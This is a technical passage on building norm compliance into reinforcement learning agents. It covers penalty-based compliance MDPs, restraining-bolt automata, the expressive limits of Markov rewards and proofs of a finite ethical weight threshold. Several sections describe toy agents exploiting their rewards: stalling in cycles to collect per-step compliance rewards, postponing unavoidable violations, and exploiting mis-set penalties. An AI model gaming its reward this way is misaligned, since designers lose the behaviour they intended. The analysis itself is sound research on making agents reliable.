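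Exceptions to a norm affect how trained agents behave. When Neufeld added a permission to eat the blue ghost, the agents went back to eating 0.851 ghosts per game, the same as the ordinary learner.

The learner must also be able to distinguish states where different norms apply. Neufeld tested this in a larger maze with a blue and an orange ghost, where the norms permitted eating only the blue one. The penalties were correct in both runs. In the first, the agent estimated its values from a few hand-made features, one of which counted nearby ghosts of either colour. It avoided both ghosts about equally, eating 0.018 blue and 0.017 orange ghosts per game. In the second, which had a separate feature for each colour, it ate 0.813 blue and 0.020 orange ghosts per game.

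### The size of the penalty

The choice of $p$ looks arbitrary, but it does not affect which policies are ethical. For two penalties $p,q<0$ and any policy $\pi$,

$$V_{N,p}^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,p\,\mathbf 1[\text{the norms forbid } a_t \text{ in } s_t]\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\pi\Big]=\frac pq\,V_{N,q}^\pi(s),$$

because a constant factor passes through sums and expectations. The factor $p/q$ is positive, so a policy that maximises one value also maximises the other. Neufeld accordingly sets $p=-1$.

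The size of the penalty matters when the agent weighs it against the task. The weighted score is $V_0+w\,V_{N,p}=V_0+w|p|\,V_{N,-1}$, so behaviour depends on the product $w|p|$. When the penalty for riding among pedestrians was 4, the courier stopped preferring the shortcut at $w=0.5$. With a penalty of 1, the shortcut's expected penalty is 0.5, and she stops preferring it at $w=2$. Neufeld's claim that the approach works regardless of the magnitude of the punishment therefore holds for a method that maximises the ethical value first, but holds for a weighted sum only if the designer chooses $w$ after fixing $p$.

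The lemma also relies on a single penalty for every violation. Suppose the courier must either ride on the pavement, with a penalty of 1, or run a red light, with a penalty of 2. The ethical policy is to ride on the pavement. Multiplying both penalties by ten does not change this, but multiplying only the first by ten makes running the red light the ethical policy. The common scale can therefore be set on technical grounds, but setting the ratios between penalties requires moral judgement.

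### Conflicting norms and broken duties

Suppose the law forbids speeding, but a stronger duty requires it when driving one's dying child to hospital. The logic derives only the stronger duty, so the parent who speeds incurs no penalty. Neufeld considers this appropriate when the conflict is outside the agent's control, but less so when the agent caused it. A courier who promises two customers delivery at the same hour can keep only one promise. If the rulebook ranks the first promise higher, she incurs no penalty for breaking the second, and nothing in $R_N$ discourages her from making both.

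Neufeld considers a smaller penalty for violating the overridden norm, which would teach agents to stay out of such situations but would also penalise the parent. The paper leaves open how to tell the two cases apart, but they differ in their history, which an MDP can represent. The designer can penalise making the second promise, or add a state variable that records who caused the conflict.

The harder case for the compliance MDP is a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, a duty that applies once another duty has been broken. A standard example is "do not kill" and "if you kill, kill gently". Suppose the norms are "do $a$" and "if you don't do $a$, do $b$", and the agent is in a state where $a$ is unavailable and it can choose between $b$ and $c$. The prover derives that $a$ is obligatory and, because the agent can take only one action at a time, that $b$ and $c$ are forbidden. Both get the same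 penalty, so the agent chooses between them based only on the task reward. Adding the chosen action to the facts does not help, because the strict rule about one action at a time defeats the defeasible rule that requires $b$.

In *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, Neufeld (2024) shows the failure in a game where a merchant gathers wood and ore and carries them to market. The norms forbid entering dangerous areas and require a merchant attacked in one to negotiate by giving up its goods. The merchant could not avoid one dangerous area. When trained with the fixed penalty, it fought the bandits there and kept its goods, because fighting and giving up the goods incurred the same penalty.

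The 2024 repair first redefines a violation as a case where, given the state and the chosen action, the logic proves that something is obligatory but cannot prove that it holds. Under the 2022 version, only forbidden actions counted as violations, which fails when several actions satisfy one duty. If unloading and singing both count as negotiating, the old translation of a duty to negotiate makes each obligatory and so forbids the other, whereas the new definition allows either.

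The repair then counts violations. In the dangerous area, fighting breaks two norms and unloading breaks one. The agent keeps the actions with the highest ethical value, narrows these to the ones with the fewest violations at the current step, and then takes the one with the highest task value. The retrained merchant unloaded its goods. Because the count depends only on the labels of the state and the action, Neufeld could also tabulate it before training. Building the table took 484 milliseconds and reduced the time for 3,000 training episodes from about 4.5 seconds to 0.02 seconds.

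However, the ethical value still includes a penalty of 1 for any step with a violation, no matter how many norms the step breaks, and the count only breaks ties at the current step. Suppose the courier can enter either of two streets without breaking a norm, but the first leads to a step where she must break one norm and the second to a step where she must break three. Both streets have an ethical value of $-\gamma$ and a current count of 0, so the choice depends on the task reward, and she may take the street that leads to three violations. Neufeld proves that the procedure minimises the expected discounted number of *steps* with violations, which is not the number of violations.

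Setting $R_N$ to minus the number of violations would close this gap. This is an ordinary reward, and maximising its value minimises the discounted number of violations. But the result then depends on how the rulebook divides up its norms, since a prohibition that appears in two versions counts twice. Neufeld is wary of graded penalties in general because the designer has to choose magnitudes again.

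### Norms about the past

None of this handles the courier's cash, because the logic evaluates each step separately. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method for rewards that depend on the history. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) adapted it to norms.

The designer begins by writing a *violation specification*, a formula that becomes true exactly when the agent has broken the norm. The language is LTLf, linear temporal logic over finite traces, which describes finite sequences of steps. $\Diamond X$ means that $X$ holds at some step, and $X\,\mathcal U\,Y$ means that $X$ holds until $Y$ does. Three patterns cover many norms:

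| Norm | Violation specification |
|---|---|
| Whenever $\beta$ holds, do $\alpha$ | $\Diamond(\beta\wedge\neg\alpha)$ |
| Once $\beta$ holds, keep $\alpha$ true until $d$ | $\Diamond(\beta\wedge(\neg d\;\mathcal U\;\neg\alpha))$ |
| Once $\beta$ holds, make $\alpha$ true before $d$ | $\Diamond(\beta\wedge(\neg\alpha\;\mathcal U\;d))$ |

The courier's norm fits the last pattern, where $\beta$ is taking cash, $\alpha$ is handing it in and $d$ is the end of the shift.

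A standard procedure turns the formula into a finite automaton, which reads the run one step at a time and stores only the information needed to check the norm. If at most one of the events happens per step, three memory states are enough for the cash norm: *nothing owed*, *cash owed* and *broken*. Taking cash moves the automaton from *nothing owed* to *cash owed*, and handing it in moves it back. If the shift ends while cash is owed, the automaton moves to *broken*.

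Next, the designer combines the automaton with the MDP. A state of the product is a pair $(q,s)$ of a memory state and an ordinary state. Write $L(s)$ for the facts that hold in $s$ and $\delta$ for the automaton's update rule. Then

$$P'\big((q',s')\mid(q,s),a\big)=\begin{cases}P(s'\mid s,a)&\text{if } q'=\delta(q,L(s)\cup\{a\}),\\0&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and the agent receives a penalty $-r$ whenever $q'$ is *broken*. Since the pair and the action determine $q'$, they also determine the penalty, as the theorems require.

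The product is equivalent to the original problem with its history-dependent penalty. The memory state is a function of the history, so a policy on pairs is a policy with memory on the original states, and any policy with memory can also run on the product. Corresponding policies generate the same runs with the same probabilities and rewards. De Giacomo and colleagues take this equivalence from earlier work by Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi. Because the product is a finite MDP, the results on existence apply to it unchanged, so some optimal policy needs no memory beyond the memory state. However, ten norms with three memory states each can multiply the number of states by $3^{10}$, or 59,049.

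A formula that begins with "eventually" stays true once it has become true. The automaton would therefore remain in *broken* and apply the penalty at every later step, whatever the agent did, so a second violation would add no further penalty. To prevent this, Neufeld and colleagues reset the automaton. For norms of the first and last pattern, it returns to its initial state after the penalty. For norms that require keeping something true, it returns to the state it was in just before the penalty, so the penalty repeats while the violation lasts and stops when it ends. They note that without the reset, their merchant would have ignored the ban on a second dangerous area after entering the first.

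The designer now chooses how violations add up. The automaton above stores only whether the courier owes cash, so if she collects from three customers and hands in nothing, she receives one penalty. Penalizing her for each customer requires a counter, and so more states. A counter can also be used to give a second offence a larger penalty than the first.

Neufeld and colleagues trained merchants under three small rulebooks, for 5,000 episodes each:

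- Entering a dangerous area cost 5 and failing to unload when attacked there cost 120. The merchant unloaded in the unavoidable area and kept out of the other one. The contrary-to-duty norm works here because it has its own formula and its own penalty.
- Extracting wood cost 100, with an exception for a merchant that carried none. They wrote the exception as a reward of 100. It applies only where the penalty does, so the two cancel and the total is never positive. The merchant extracted wood once.
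- Missing a sunset deadline at the market cost 50. The merchant took a shorter and less profitable route.

These penalties were originally found by trial and error. *Built to Behave* (Tulcan, 2026) computes them automatically and adds priorities among norms. Another version of the method in the thesis permits violating a norm when the values behind it justify the violation.

### Why rewarding compliance prolongs the run

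The original restraining bolt rewards the agent when a desired formula holds. For a conditional norm, that formula also holds when the norm does not apply, so the agent gets a reward for every step in which it does not violate the norm. Neufeld and colleagues saw agents get stuck in cycles to collect this reward.

They work through a small example with $\gamma=0.9$. A merchant under attack can fight its way out, extract ore from a rock for 50 points, and deliver it to the market for 100. On the way it passes a tree whose wood is worth as much as the ore, but the norm forbids extracting it. The merchant receives a reward $r$ for each step without a violation. By their calculation, it leaves the wood alone only if $r$ is above 103.1. But it can also collect $r$ by staying where it is and repeatedly trying an escape that always fails, until accumulated damage ends the run after 15 attempts with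 a loss of 50. Going to market is better than this only if $r$ is below 60.0, so no $r$ meets both conditions.

The first figure assumes that the merchant gets $r$ again after a violation. Under the formal definition, "never extract wood" stays false once the merchant has extracted some, so the merchant would also lose all later payments, and any $r$ above 22.0 would protect the tree. The conclusion still holds, because the merchant can stall for a few steps and then do everything right. If leaving at once is worth $V$, waiting one step first is worth $r+0.9V$, which is more whenever $r>0.1V$. This holds here for any $r$ above 21.6, so every reward large enough to protect the tree also makes stalling worthwhile.

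If violations are penalized, a compliant step earns zero, and a longer run gains nothing by itself. Rewarding each compliant step with $r$ instead, with rewards resuming after a violation, is the same as giving $r$ at every step and subtracting $r$ for each violation. In a process that never ends, the constant reward adds the same amount to every policy's return, so their ranking doesn't change. When runs end and the rewards stop, the constant reward adds $r(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$ to the return of a run of $T$ steps, which grows with $T$.

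Penalties have a timing problem of their own. An agent that cannot avoid a violation gains by postponing it, since discounting shrinks the penalty.

### What discounting does to a count

Because of the same shrinkage, more violations can carry a smaller total penalty than fewer. As with least-violating policies, two violations ten steps away have a total penalty of 0.70 at $\gamma=0.9$, against 1 for a single violation now. Even ten violations at step 22 are penalized less than one now.

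On a map with four dangerous areas, Neufeld's merchant entered one that it could have avoided, because the detour would have forced it through two others. Neufeld presents this as an advantage of minimising violations over the whole run, but the advantage depends on how soon the later violations would occur. At a discount factor of 0.9, two later violations on about the same step outweigh one immediate violation only if they occur within the next six steps.

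A discount factor closer to 1 reduces the distortion. At 0.99, two violations receive a smaller discounted penalty than one immediate violation only from step 69 onwards. But changing the factor also changes how the agent values its task. The designer could use 0.99 only for the penalties, but a weighted sum with two discount factors is not the value of an ordinary MDP on the same states, so the classical theorem no longer applies.

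### Norms that no reward can express

If respecting the norms means maximising one ethical reward from every state, the norms that qualify are those that amount to a list of allowed actions in each state. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that a set of policies is the set of optimal policies for some reward exactly when it consists of all policies that give zero probability to actions off such a list. Given the list, a reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for all others makes exactly those policies optimal. Conversely, given a reward, the greedy actions in each state form the list.

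The norm "always go in the same direction" cannot be expressed as a list of acceptable actions for each state. Always going left is acceptable and so is always going right, so the list would have to include both directions in every state, and mixing them would then be optimal too. Recording the first direction taken in the state solves this problem. Adding memory does not help with norms that require chance. If two customers want the last delivery slot and the courier must toss a fair coin, no reward makes the fair toss the only optimal policy, and this result also applies to the MDP enlarged with memory.

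In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study whether a reward can make every policy on a designer's list of acceptable policies optimal, and no others. They consider deterministic policies, judged by their value from the start state. They prove that some lists have no such reward, and give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds one or shows that none exists. A weaker criterion requires only that every acceptable policy score higher than every unacceptable one. Suppose the courier may sound her horn in at most one of two quiet streets. The three acceptable policies are to sound it in neither street, only in the first, or only in the second. Any reward that makes all three optimal also makes sounding it in both streets optimal. A small penalty per use meets the weaker criterion, but an agent that maximises this reward never uses the horn, which is stricter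 than the norm requires. The norm needs a limit on total use instead.

If two policies differ only in a state that neither ever reaches, no reward can rank one above the other. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats such policies as interchangeable because they lead to the same distribution of outcomes. That seems right for norms about conduct, but it may not be for norms about character, which includes what an agent would do in situations that never arise.

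Several rewards, each with a required minimum, can express more norms than a single reward can. Miura (2023) proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that such minimums can separate acceptable from unacceptable policies exactly when no unacceptable policy's occupancy measure is a mixture of the acceptable policies' occupancy measures. The occupancy measures of deterministic policies are corners of the occupancy polytope, and a corner is never a mixture of other points. Any set of acceptable deterministic policies can therefore be separated from the remaining deterministic policies, provided that no acceptable policy shares its occupancy measure with an unacceptable one. The proof may use a separate reward for each unacceptable policy, so the number of rewards can be almost $|A|^{|S|}$.

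Miura illustrates the result with an agent that has two actions in each of two states and must take a different action in each state. Whenever the agent takes the second action, one reward gives 1 and the other gives −1. At $\gamma=0.9$, minimums of 2 and −8 keep the discounted total of second actions between 2 and 8. An agent that always takes the second action has a total of 10 and one that never does has 0, so both fail, while the two acceptable policies pass. But an agent that chooses by coin toss in each state has a total of 5 and also passes, although it often takes the same action in both states. Miura's theorem covers only the policies on the list, so a designer who maximises the task reward under these minimums may get a randomised policy that the norm was meant to exclude.

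*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an environment with an ordering of policies that linear temporal logic can express and rewards on states and actions cannot, and another where the reverse holds. In a deterministic environment, each deterministic policy produces a single run, and a formula is either true or false of that run, so it can sort policies into two classes but cannot give three policies three different ranks. Attaching penalties to violation specifications, and resetting those specifications, makes it possible to represent degrees of violation, which the formula alone cannot do.

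### The objection from virtue ethics

Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) argue in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* that both rules and rewards are the wrong basis for ethical agents. Rules have to be written in advance and cope badly with ambiguity and changing conditions. A single reward compresses different moral concerns into one number, which hides the trade-offs between them and encourages the agent to exploit the measure. Ghasemi and Crowley want designers to aim for virtues, meaning dispositions that stay stable when incentives, partners or contexts change. The paper presents a critique and a research agenda, and reports no new experiments.

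The point about changing incentives applies to weighted sums, since tripling the delivery reward sent the courier back into the pedestrian lane. It does not apply to ethical policies themselves, because whether a policy is ethical depends on the ethical rewards and the transition probabilities, not on the task reward. An agent that stores the ethically greedy actions for each state, and uses the task reward only to choose among them, stays ethical however large that reward is. A change of partners is harder to handle because it alters the transition probabilities, which may change the ethically greedy actions.

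The objection that penalties hide trade-offs is partly right. Separate rewards keep the task and the norms apart until the designer chooses a weight. Within $R_N$, however, penalties of 5 and 120 make one violation of one norm count as much as 24 violations of another, and the agent's behaviour may not reveal that ratio until the norms conflict. An agent can also exploit penalties that are set wrongly, and no theorem about optimal policies protects against setting them wrongly.

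Ghasemi and Crowley leave open whether all ethical guidance in reinforcement learning reduces to a single scalar reward. At least one method they recommend does not, if a reward means a number attached to states and actions. *Affinity-based* learning maximises the expected task reward minus $\lambda L$, where $L$ is the mean squared difference between the agent's action probabilities and those of a virtuous template $\pi_0$. If the task reward is zero and $\pi_0$ chooses between two actions with equal probability, the only optimal policy is to do the same, and no reward on states and actions can make that policy the only optimum. The objective is still a single number, but it is no longer linear in the occupancy measure, so the guarantees for ordinary MDPs do not carry over. The method also shares a difficulty they raise against rules, which is that someone has to write down in advance how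 a virtuous agent would act, and they concede that choosing $\pi_0$ is hard in complex settings.

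## When one weighted reward has only ethical optima

Once a designer has settled the ethical rewards, they only have to choose the ethical weight. In the courier example, any ethical weight above 1 leads to the ethical-optimal policy. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that such a weight exists for every finite problem of this kind that has at least one ethical policy (their Condition 1).

*Theorem 1.* In a finite discounted MDP with rewards $(R_0,R_N,R_E)$ and at least one ethical policy, there is a weight $w>0$ such that every optimal policy for the single reward $R_0+w(R_N+R_E)$ is ethical-optimal.

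### The proof

For a fixed start distribution, let $G^*$ be the highest total ethical value. If an ethical policy exists, then a policy is ethical exactly when its total ethical value is $G^*$. Let $\pi^*$ be a deterministic ethical-optimal policy and $V_0^*$ its task value.

Now take a deterministic policy $\rho$ that is not ethical, so that $G^\rho<G^*$. At weight $w$, the score of $\pi^*$ exceeds that of $\rho$ by

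$$w\,(G^*-G^\rho)-(V_0^\rho-V_0^*),$$

which is positive exactly when

$$w>\frac{V_0^\rho-V_0^*}{G^*-G^\rho}.$$

The numerator is the task value that $\rho$ gains over $\pi^*$, and the denominator is the ethical value that it loses. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, so one of these ratios is the largest. This is the threshold weight $w^*$. (If the largest ratio is negative, or if every policy is ethical, set $w^*=0$.)

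For weights above $w^*$, no unethical deterministic policy is optimal. The ethical ones all have the same total $G^*$, so the weighted term adds the same amount to each of their scores, and only those with the highest task value can be optimal. Every deterministic optimal policy is therefore ethical-optimal.

An optimal policy may also randomise, but only among optimal actions, so its occupancy measure is a mixture of the best corners of the polytope, each of which belongs to a deterministic optimal policy. These deterministic policies are all ethical-optimal, so they share the same $V_0$, $V_N$ and $V_E$. Values are linear in the occupancy measure, so the mixture has the same three values and is ethical-optimal too. The argument also covers policies with memory, since each shares its occupancy measure with a stationary policy.

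If the threshold $w^*$ is positive, some unethical policy ties with $\pi^*$ at $w=w^*$ and scores higher than $\pi^*$ below it. For the courier, the ethical-optimal policy has a task value of 8.1 and an ethical total of 0.9. The shortcut's ratio of task gain to ethical loss is (10 − 8.1)/(0.9 + 2), or about 0.66, and the ratio for riding past the branch is (9 − 8.1)/0.9 = 1, so $w^*=1$. Riding past the branch sets the threshold even though it is the less serious violation, because it gains less on the task than the shortcut but loses far less ethically.

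Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues published only a sketch of this proof. A longer version by Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, states that the largest required weight exists because there are finitely many deterministic policies. It considers only deterministic policies, "without loss of generality", and cites the policy improvement theorem. That theorem guarantees that some optimal policy is deterministic, but it does not show that the randomised optimal policies are ethical, which the embedding problem also requires. The argument about corners covers those policies too.

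Both papers compare policies from every state, whereas the proof above fixes the starting state. This matters little because each starting state has its own finite threshold. If the weight is above all of them, any policy that is optimal from every state is also ethical-optimal from every state.

The two ethical rewards can also have different weights. If an ethical policy exists, an unethical policy may fall short of the maximum $V_N$ or $V_E$, but it cannot exceed either maximum. Raising either weight separately therefore never improves an unethical policy relative to $\pi^*$, so any two weights that both exceed $w^*$ are sufficient.

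### A bound that needs no list of policies

The formula for $w^*$ ranges over all deterministic policies, and a model with 20 states and 4 actions has about a trillion of them. A cruder bound requires solving only one ordinary MDP, with the reward $R_N+R_E$.

Write $G^*(s)$ for the highest ethical total from state $s$, and $Q_G^*(s,a)$ for the highest total after taking action $a$ there. The difference $G^*(s)-Q_G^*(s,a)$ is the ethical loss from that one action, assuming that the agent behaves as well as possible afterwards. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest of these losses that is not zero. (If all are zero, every policy maximises the total and any positive weight works.) Then every weight

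$$w>\frac{\max R_0-\min R_0}{(1-\gamma)\,\Delta}$$

is large enough.

To see why, suppose that at such a weight an optimal policy sometimes reaches a state $s$ and takes an action $a$ there with a positive ethical loss. An optimal policy takes only actions that are greedy for the weighted reward, so taking $a$ and then continuing with the policy must be optimal from $s$. Compare this with a policy that maximises the ethical total from $s$. Taking $a$ loses at least $\Delta$ ethically, because no later action can undo the loss. It gains at most $\max R_0-\min R_0$ per step on the task, or $(\max R_0-\min R_0)/(1-\gamma)$ in total. At the assumed weight, the ethical loss outweighs this gain, so the ethically maximising policy scores higher from $s$, which is a contradiction. The optimal policy therefore takes only ethically greedy actions, attains $G^*$ from the start and is ethical. As before,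 it must then also be ethical-optimal.

For the courier, task rewards range from 0 to 10, and the smallest positive loss is 1, from riding past the branch. The bound is therefore 10/(0.1 × 1) = 100, while the true threshold is 1. Most of the excess comes from the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, which covers the case where one unethical act lets an agent earn 10 at every step forever, though the courier is paid only once. The same proof works if 10/0.1 is replaced by the largest gap, over all states, between the best and worst task values from that state. Her largest gap is 10 − 8.1 = 1.9, at the depot, so any weight above 1.9/1 = 1.9 is enough.

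In work on safe reinforcement learning, *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula with a similar structure for undiscounted tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal or an unsafe state. The formula sets a penalty on unsafe states that makes every optimal policy minimise the chance of ending in one. The penalty's size is $(R_{\max}-R_{\min})D/C$, or the size of the worst ordinary reward if that is a larger penalty. The diameter $D$, which takes the place of $1/(1-\gamma)$, is the longest expected time that any policy takes to finish. The controllability $C$, which takes the place of $\Delta$, measures how much the choice of policy changes the chance of ending safely.

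They define $C$ as a minimum over all pairs of different policies, so an environment with two equally safe routes has $C=0$ and the formula fails. $\Delta$ doesn't have this problem because it excludes losses of zero. Their theorem is also too strong, because it states that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe whatever the task rewards are. If the safest route also earns the most task reward, the agent takes it without any penalty.

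### Why a finite price exists

The theorem also has a geometric reading. The ethical total is linear in the occupancy measure, so the policies that maximise it form a face of the occupancy polytope: a corner, an edge or a larger flat side. Finding an ethical-optimal policy means maximising $V_0$ on that face, which is the constrained problem

$$\max_\pi V_0^\pi\quad\text{subject to}\quad G^\pi\ge G^*.$$

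A Lagrange multiplier for this problem is a penalty $w$ per unit of ethical shortfall at which no policy gains by breaking the constraint. A finite multiplier exists because the problem is a linear programme, and every linear programme with an optimal solution has one, even without Slater's condition. That condition is the usual textbook guarantee of a finite multiplier, and it requires some policy to satisfy the constraint strictly. No policy can do so here, because none has an ethical total above the maximum.

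A plot of the courier's policies shows where the threshold weight comes from. With the ethical total on the horizontal axis and the task value on the vertical, her three policies are the points (−2, 10), (0, 9) and (0.9, 8.1). The upper boundary of the region they span falls by 0.5 per unit between the first two points and by 1 per unit between the last two. The threshold weight is the steepness of the last edge, which is 1 here. A polygon has finitely many edges, so its upper boundary has a last edge. That edge reaches the right-hand end from the left, so it cannot be vertical and its steepness is finite.

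The Public Civility Game has the same structure. In the conference version, the agent's ethical policy is at (2.4, 0.59) and the policy that only keeps the norm is at (0, 2.27), which gives a threshold of 1.68/2.4 = 0.7. In the longer version, the other agent has a 50% chance of hesitating at the first step. This moves the norm-keeping policy to (1.2, 1.43), halfway along the old edge, so the edge is equally steep and the threshold is still 0.7.

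Because Slater's condition fails, every weight above $w^*$ is also a valid Lagrange multiplier, so a designer who sets the weight higher than necessary still gets the right optimal policies. If a norm allows some violation, however, a weight that is too large makes the agent stricter than the norm requires.

The penalty must also grow in proportion to the shortfall. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, notes that smooth penalties such as quadratic ones typically reproduce a constrained problem only as their coefficient goes to infinity. Suppose the courier's score were $V_0-\kappa(G^*-G)^2$. If she sometimes clears the branch and sometimes rides past it, a shortfall of $u$ raises her task value by $u$ and incurs a penalty of $\kappa u^2$. When $\kappa$ is above about 0.56, her best shortfall is $u=1/(2\kappa)$, which is never zero. Even at $\kappa=10$, she rides past the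 branch about one time in eighteen. A quadratic penalty is almost flat near zero, so it barely discourages small lapses, while a linear penalty rises at the same rate from the start.

### Rare and distant violations

Theorem 1 guarantees a finite weight for each MDP, but no single weight works for all of them, even when the rewards stay within fixed limits. Suppose the courier chooses between a shortcut worth 10 and a long road worth 6. The shortcut leads to a violation with probability $p$, at a penalty of 1, and the long road never does. The shortcut earns 4 more on the task but has an expected penalty of $p$, so the weight must exceed $4/p$. This threshold is 8 at $p=0.5$, 400 at $p=0.01$, and four million at $p=10^{-6}$. At $p=0$ the shortcut breaks no norm, so the threshold is zero.

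An error in the estimate of $p$ can therefore undo the guarantee. A designer who believes that $p$ is 0.02 needs a weight above 200 and might choose 250 to leave a 25 per cent margin. If the true probability is 0.01, the shortcut scores 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 against 6 for the long road, and the courier takes the shortcut on every ride.

Delay, like rarity, makes $\Delta$ small. If an action gains 4 now and commits the courier to a certain violation 44 steps later, discounting at $\gamma=0.9$ shrinks the penalty of 1 to about 0.0097, so the weight must exceed about 412. Low controllability $C$ in Nangue Tasse and colleagues' formula has a similar effect. In their four-state example, a probability $p$ governs the random results of the agent's actions, and $C=|1-2p|$. At $p=0.49$ the factor $1/C$ is 50, and at $p=0.5$ the agent's choices no longer affect its safety.

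Very large weights are valid in theory but hard to train with. At $p=0.01$ and a weight of 500, the shortcut gives a reward of 10 on 99 rides out of 100 and −490 on the other. Its average is 5, just below the long road's 6, but the standard deviation is about 50. The courier would need about 2,500 rides on the shortcut to bring the standard error of her estimate down to 1, which is the difference between the two averages. *CSPO* warns that large penalty coefficients can amplify the variance of gradient estimates and make agents overly conservative. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) also cites poor exploration and numerical ill-conditioning, and recommends the smallest penalty that is large enough. Larger penalties lengthened training in Nangue Tasse and colleagues' grid world, where an agent had to avoid lava while random moves sometimes replaced its own.

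Even if the short road carries only a one-in-a-million chance of a minor offence, an ethical policy has to take the long road and give up 40 per cent of its task value. A weight above four million enforces this. A designer who finds the result absurd needs to change the norm so that it explicitly permits a small risk. Lowering the weight is not enough, because the definition of an ethical policy rules out any compromise.

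### Infinitely many choices

The proof picks the largest of finitely many ratios. With infinitely many policies there may be no largest one, even in a problem with a single decision. Suppose the courier chooses how far to exceed a speed limit, on a scale $x$ from 0 to 1. Speeding earns a task reward of $\sqrt x$ and a penalty of $x$. The only ethical choice is $x=0$, and it is also ethical-optimal. At weight $w$, her score is $\sqrt x-wx$, and setting its derivative to zero gives

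$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt x}=w,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{1}{4w^2}$$

for any $w\ge\tfrac12$. (Below that, she speeds as much as she can.) At a weight of 10 she still speeds by 0.0025, and no finite weight brings her to zero.

In this example, the rewards are continuous and bounded, an ethical policy exists, and every weight has an optimal choice. But the ratio of task gain to ethical loss is $\sqrt x/x=1/\sqrt x$, which has no upper limit as $x$ shrinks. On the plot of task value against ethical total, the boundary is now a curve that becomes vertical at the ethical end. Slater's condition fails here as before, and without a polygon, nothing guarantees that a finite weight is enough.

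Rounding her speed to a grid restores the theorem, but the threshold depends on the grid. If $x$ must be a multiple of 0.01, the smallest offence sets $w^*=1/\sqrt{0.01}=10$. With multiples of 0.0001, it is 100. A finite weight can still work with infinitely many actions. If speeding earned $3x$ instead of $\sqrt x$, any weight above 3 would keep her at the limit. A finite weight works exactly when the task gain is at most a fixed multiple of the ethical loss.

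Infinitely many states can cause the same problem. Suppose each of infinitely many depots has its own copy of the earlier shortcut, with a violation probability of $1/n$ at depot $n$. The threshold at depot $n$ is $4n$, so no single weight works at every depot.

A weaker guarantee survives without any finiteness. Suppose an ethical-optimal policy exists and no policy's task value exceeds $V_0^*$ by more than $B$. An optimal policy $\pi$ of the weighted problem scores at least as high as the ethical-optimal one, so

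$$w\,(G^*-G^\pi)\le V_0^\pi-V_0^*\le B,\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad G^*-G^\pi\le\frac{B}{w}.$$

Raising the weight therefore always drives the ethical shortfall towards zero. In the speeding example, $B=1$, and the shortfall of $1/(4w^2)$ is well within the bound. A tiny shortfall may be good enough for a norm about pollution or noise, but for a norm against theft, a small expected penalty may mean that the agent still steals, though rarely.

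One could try to avoid the limit by making the penalty infinite. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes this as the way to represent strict safety requirements in an MDP, by giving every state-action pair outside an admissible set an infinite cost. This stops the courier from speeding at all. But a policy can then have a finite cost only from states that pass the test for violation-free policies. From any other state, every policy has the same infinite cost, so the agent has no reason to limit itself to one small violation, even when it could. Infinite rewards for praiseworthy acts would be worse, because a policy that earned one and also broke a norm would have no defined score.

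Removing the discount from the ethical reward can leave the weighted problem with no optimal policy. In the wallet example, waiting one step longer improves the courier's score at any positive weight. The statement that every optimal policy is ethical-optimal is then only vacuously true.

### When praise pays for violations

If no ethical policy exists, the proof still shows that, above some finite weight, every optimal policy maximises the total $V_N+V_E$ and has the highest task value among the policies that do. But when duty and praise conflict, a policy that breaks a norm may have the highest total.

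For the passer-by at the locked gate, equal weights $w$ give trespassing an ethical score of $(-5+10)w=5w$ and staying away a score of 0. Suppose the rescue also reduces his task value by 20. He then obeys the norm when $w<4$, because the lost task value outweighs the ethical gain, and breaks it when $w>4$. Raising the ethical weight, which fixed every other failure so far, therefore causes him to trespass here.

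Trespassing to save someone may well be right, but the same arithmetic also favours violations that are harder to justify. At $\gamma=0.9$, one violation with a penalty of 5 is worthwhile if it lets the agent do a minor good deed worth 1 at every later step, since these discounted rewards add up to 9.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues keep $R_N$ and $R_E$ separate to prevent this trade, but the theorem weights them equally and so adds them back together. Condition 1 prevents the trade, because an agent that can maximise both rewards at once never has to give up one for the other. If the condition fails, keeping the components separate prevents the trade only if they also get separate weights. The passer-by stays away at every scale if the weight on violations is more than twice the weight on praise, but choosing that ratio means ranking the two concerns.

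### The objection about scale

Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) argue in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* that the ethical, legal and safety frameworks proposed for AI all require decisions that consider several potentially conflicting factors. The warning about reward scale that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues repeat comes from this paper.

The threshold depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying the task reward by a constant $c>0$ multiplies every task gain in the proof's ratios, and so the threshold, by $c$, while multiplying both ethical rewards by $c$ divides the threshold by $c$. When the courier's delivery reward tripled, her threshold rose from 1 to 3, so a weight of 1.2 was no longer enough. In the Public Civility Game, ethical rewards a tenth as large would raise the threshold from 0.7 to 7.

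The theorem guarantees a sufficient weight for every reward scale, but the objection concerns a weight that was fixed before the scale changed. The objection still applies if a designer copies a weight from another problem or the agent later gets a task with larger rewards, but a designer who knows the MDP can answer it by computing the weight for that MDP.

The one-step bound is more informative than the theorem because it separates the task from $\Delta$, which depends only on the ethical rewards, the transitions and the discount factor. The task affects the bound only through the range of $R_0$. On the courier's map, any weight above 100 therefore works for every task whose rewards span at most 10. The designer needs only a limit on the range of the task reward, and can enforce one by clipping the reward. However, the same weight may fail if the map changes. For example, a new alley with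 a one-in-a-thousand risk of a violation can reduce $\Delta$ enough to make the old weight too low.

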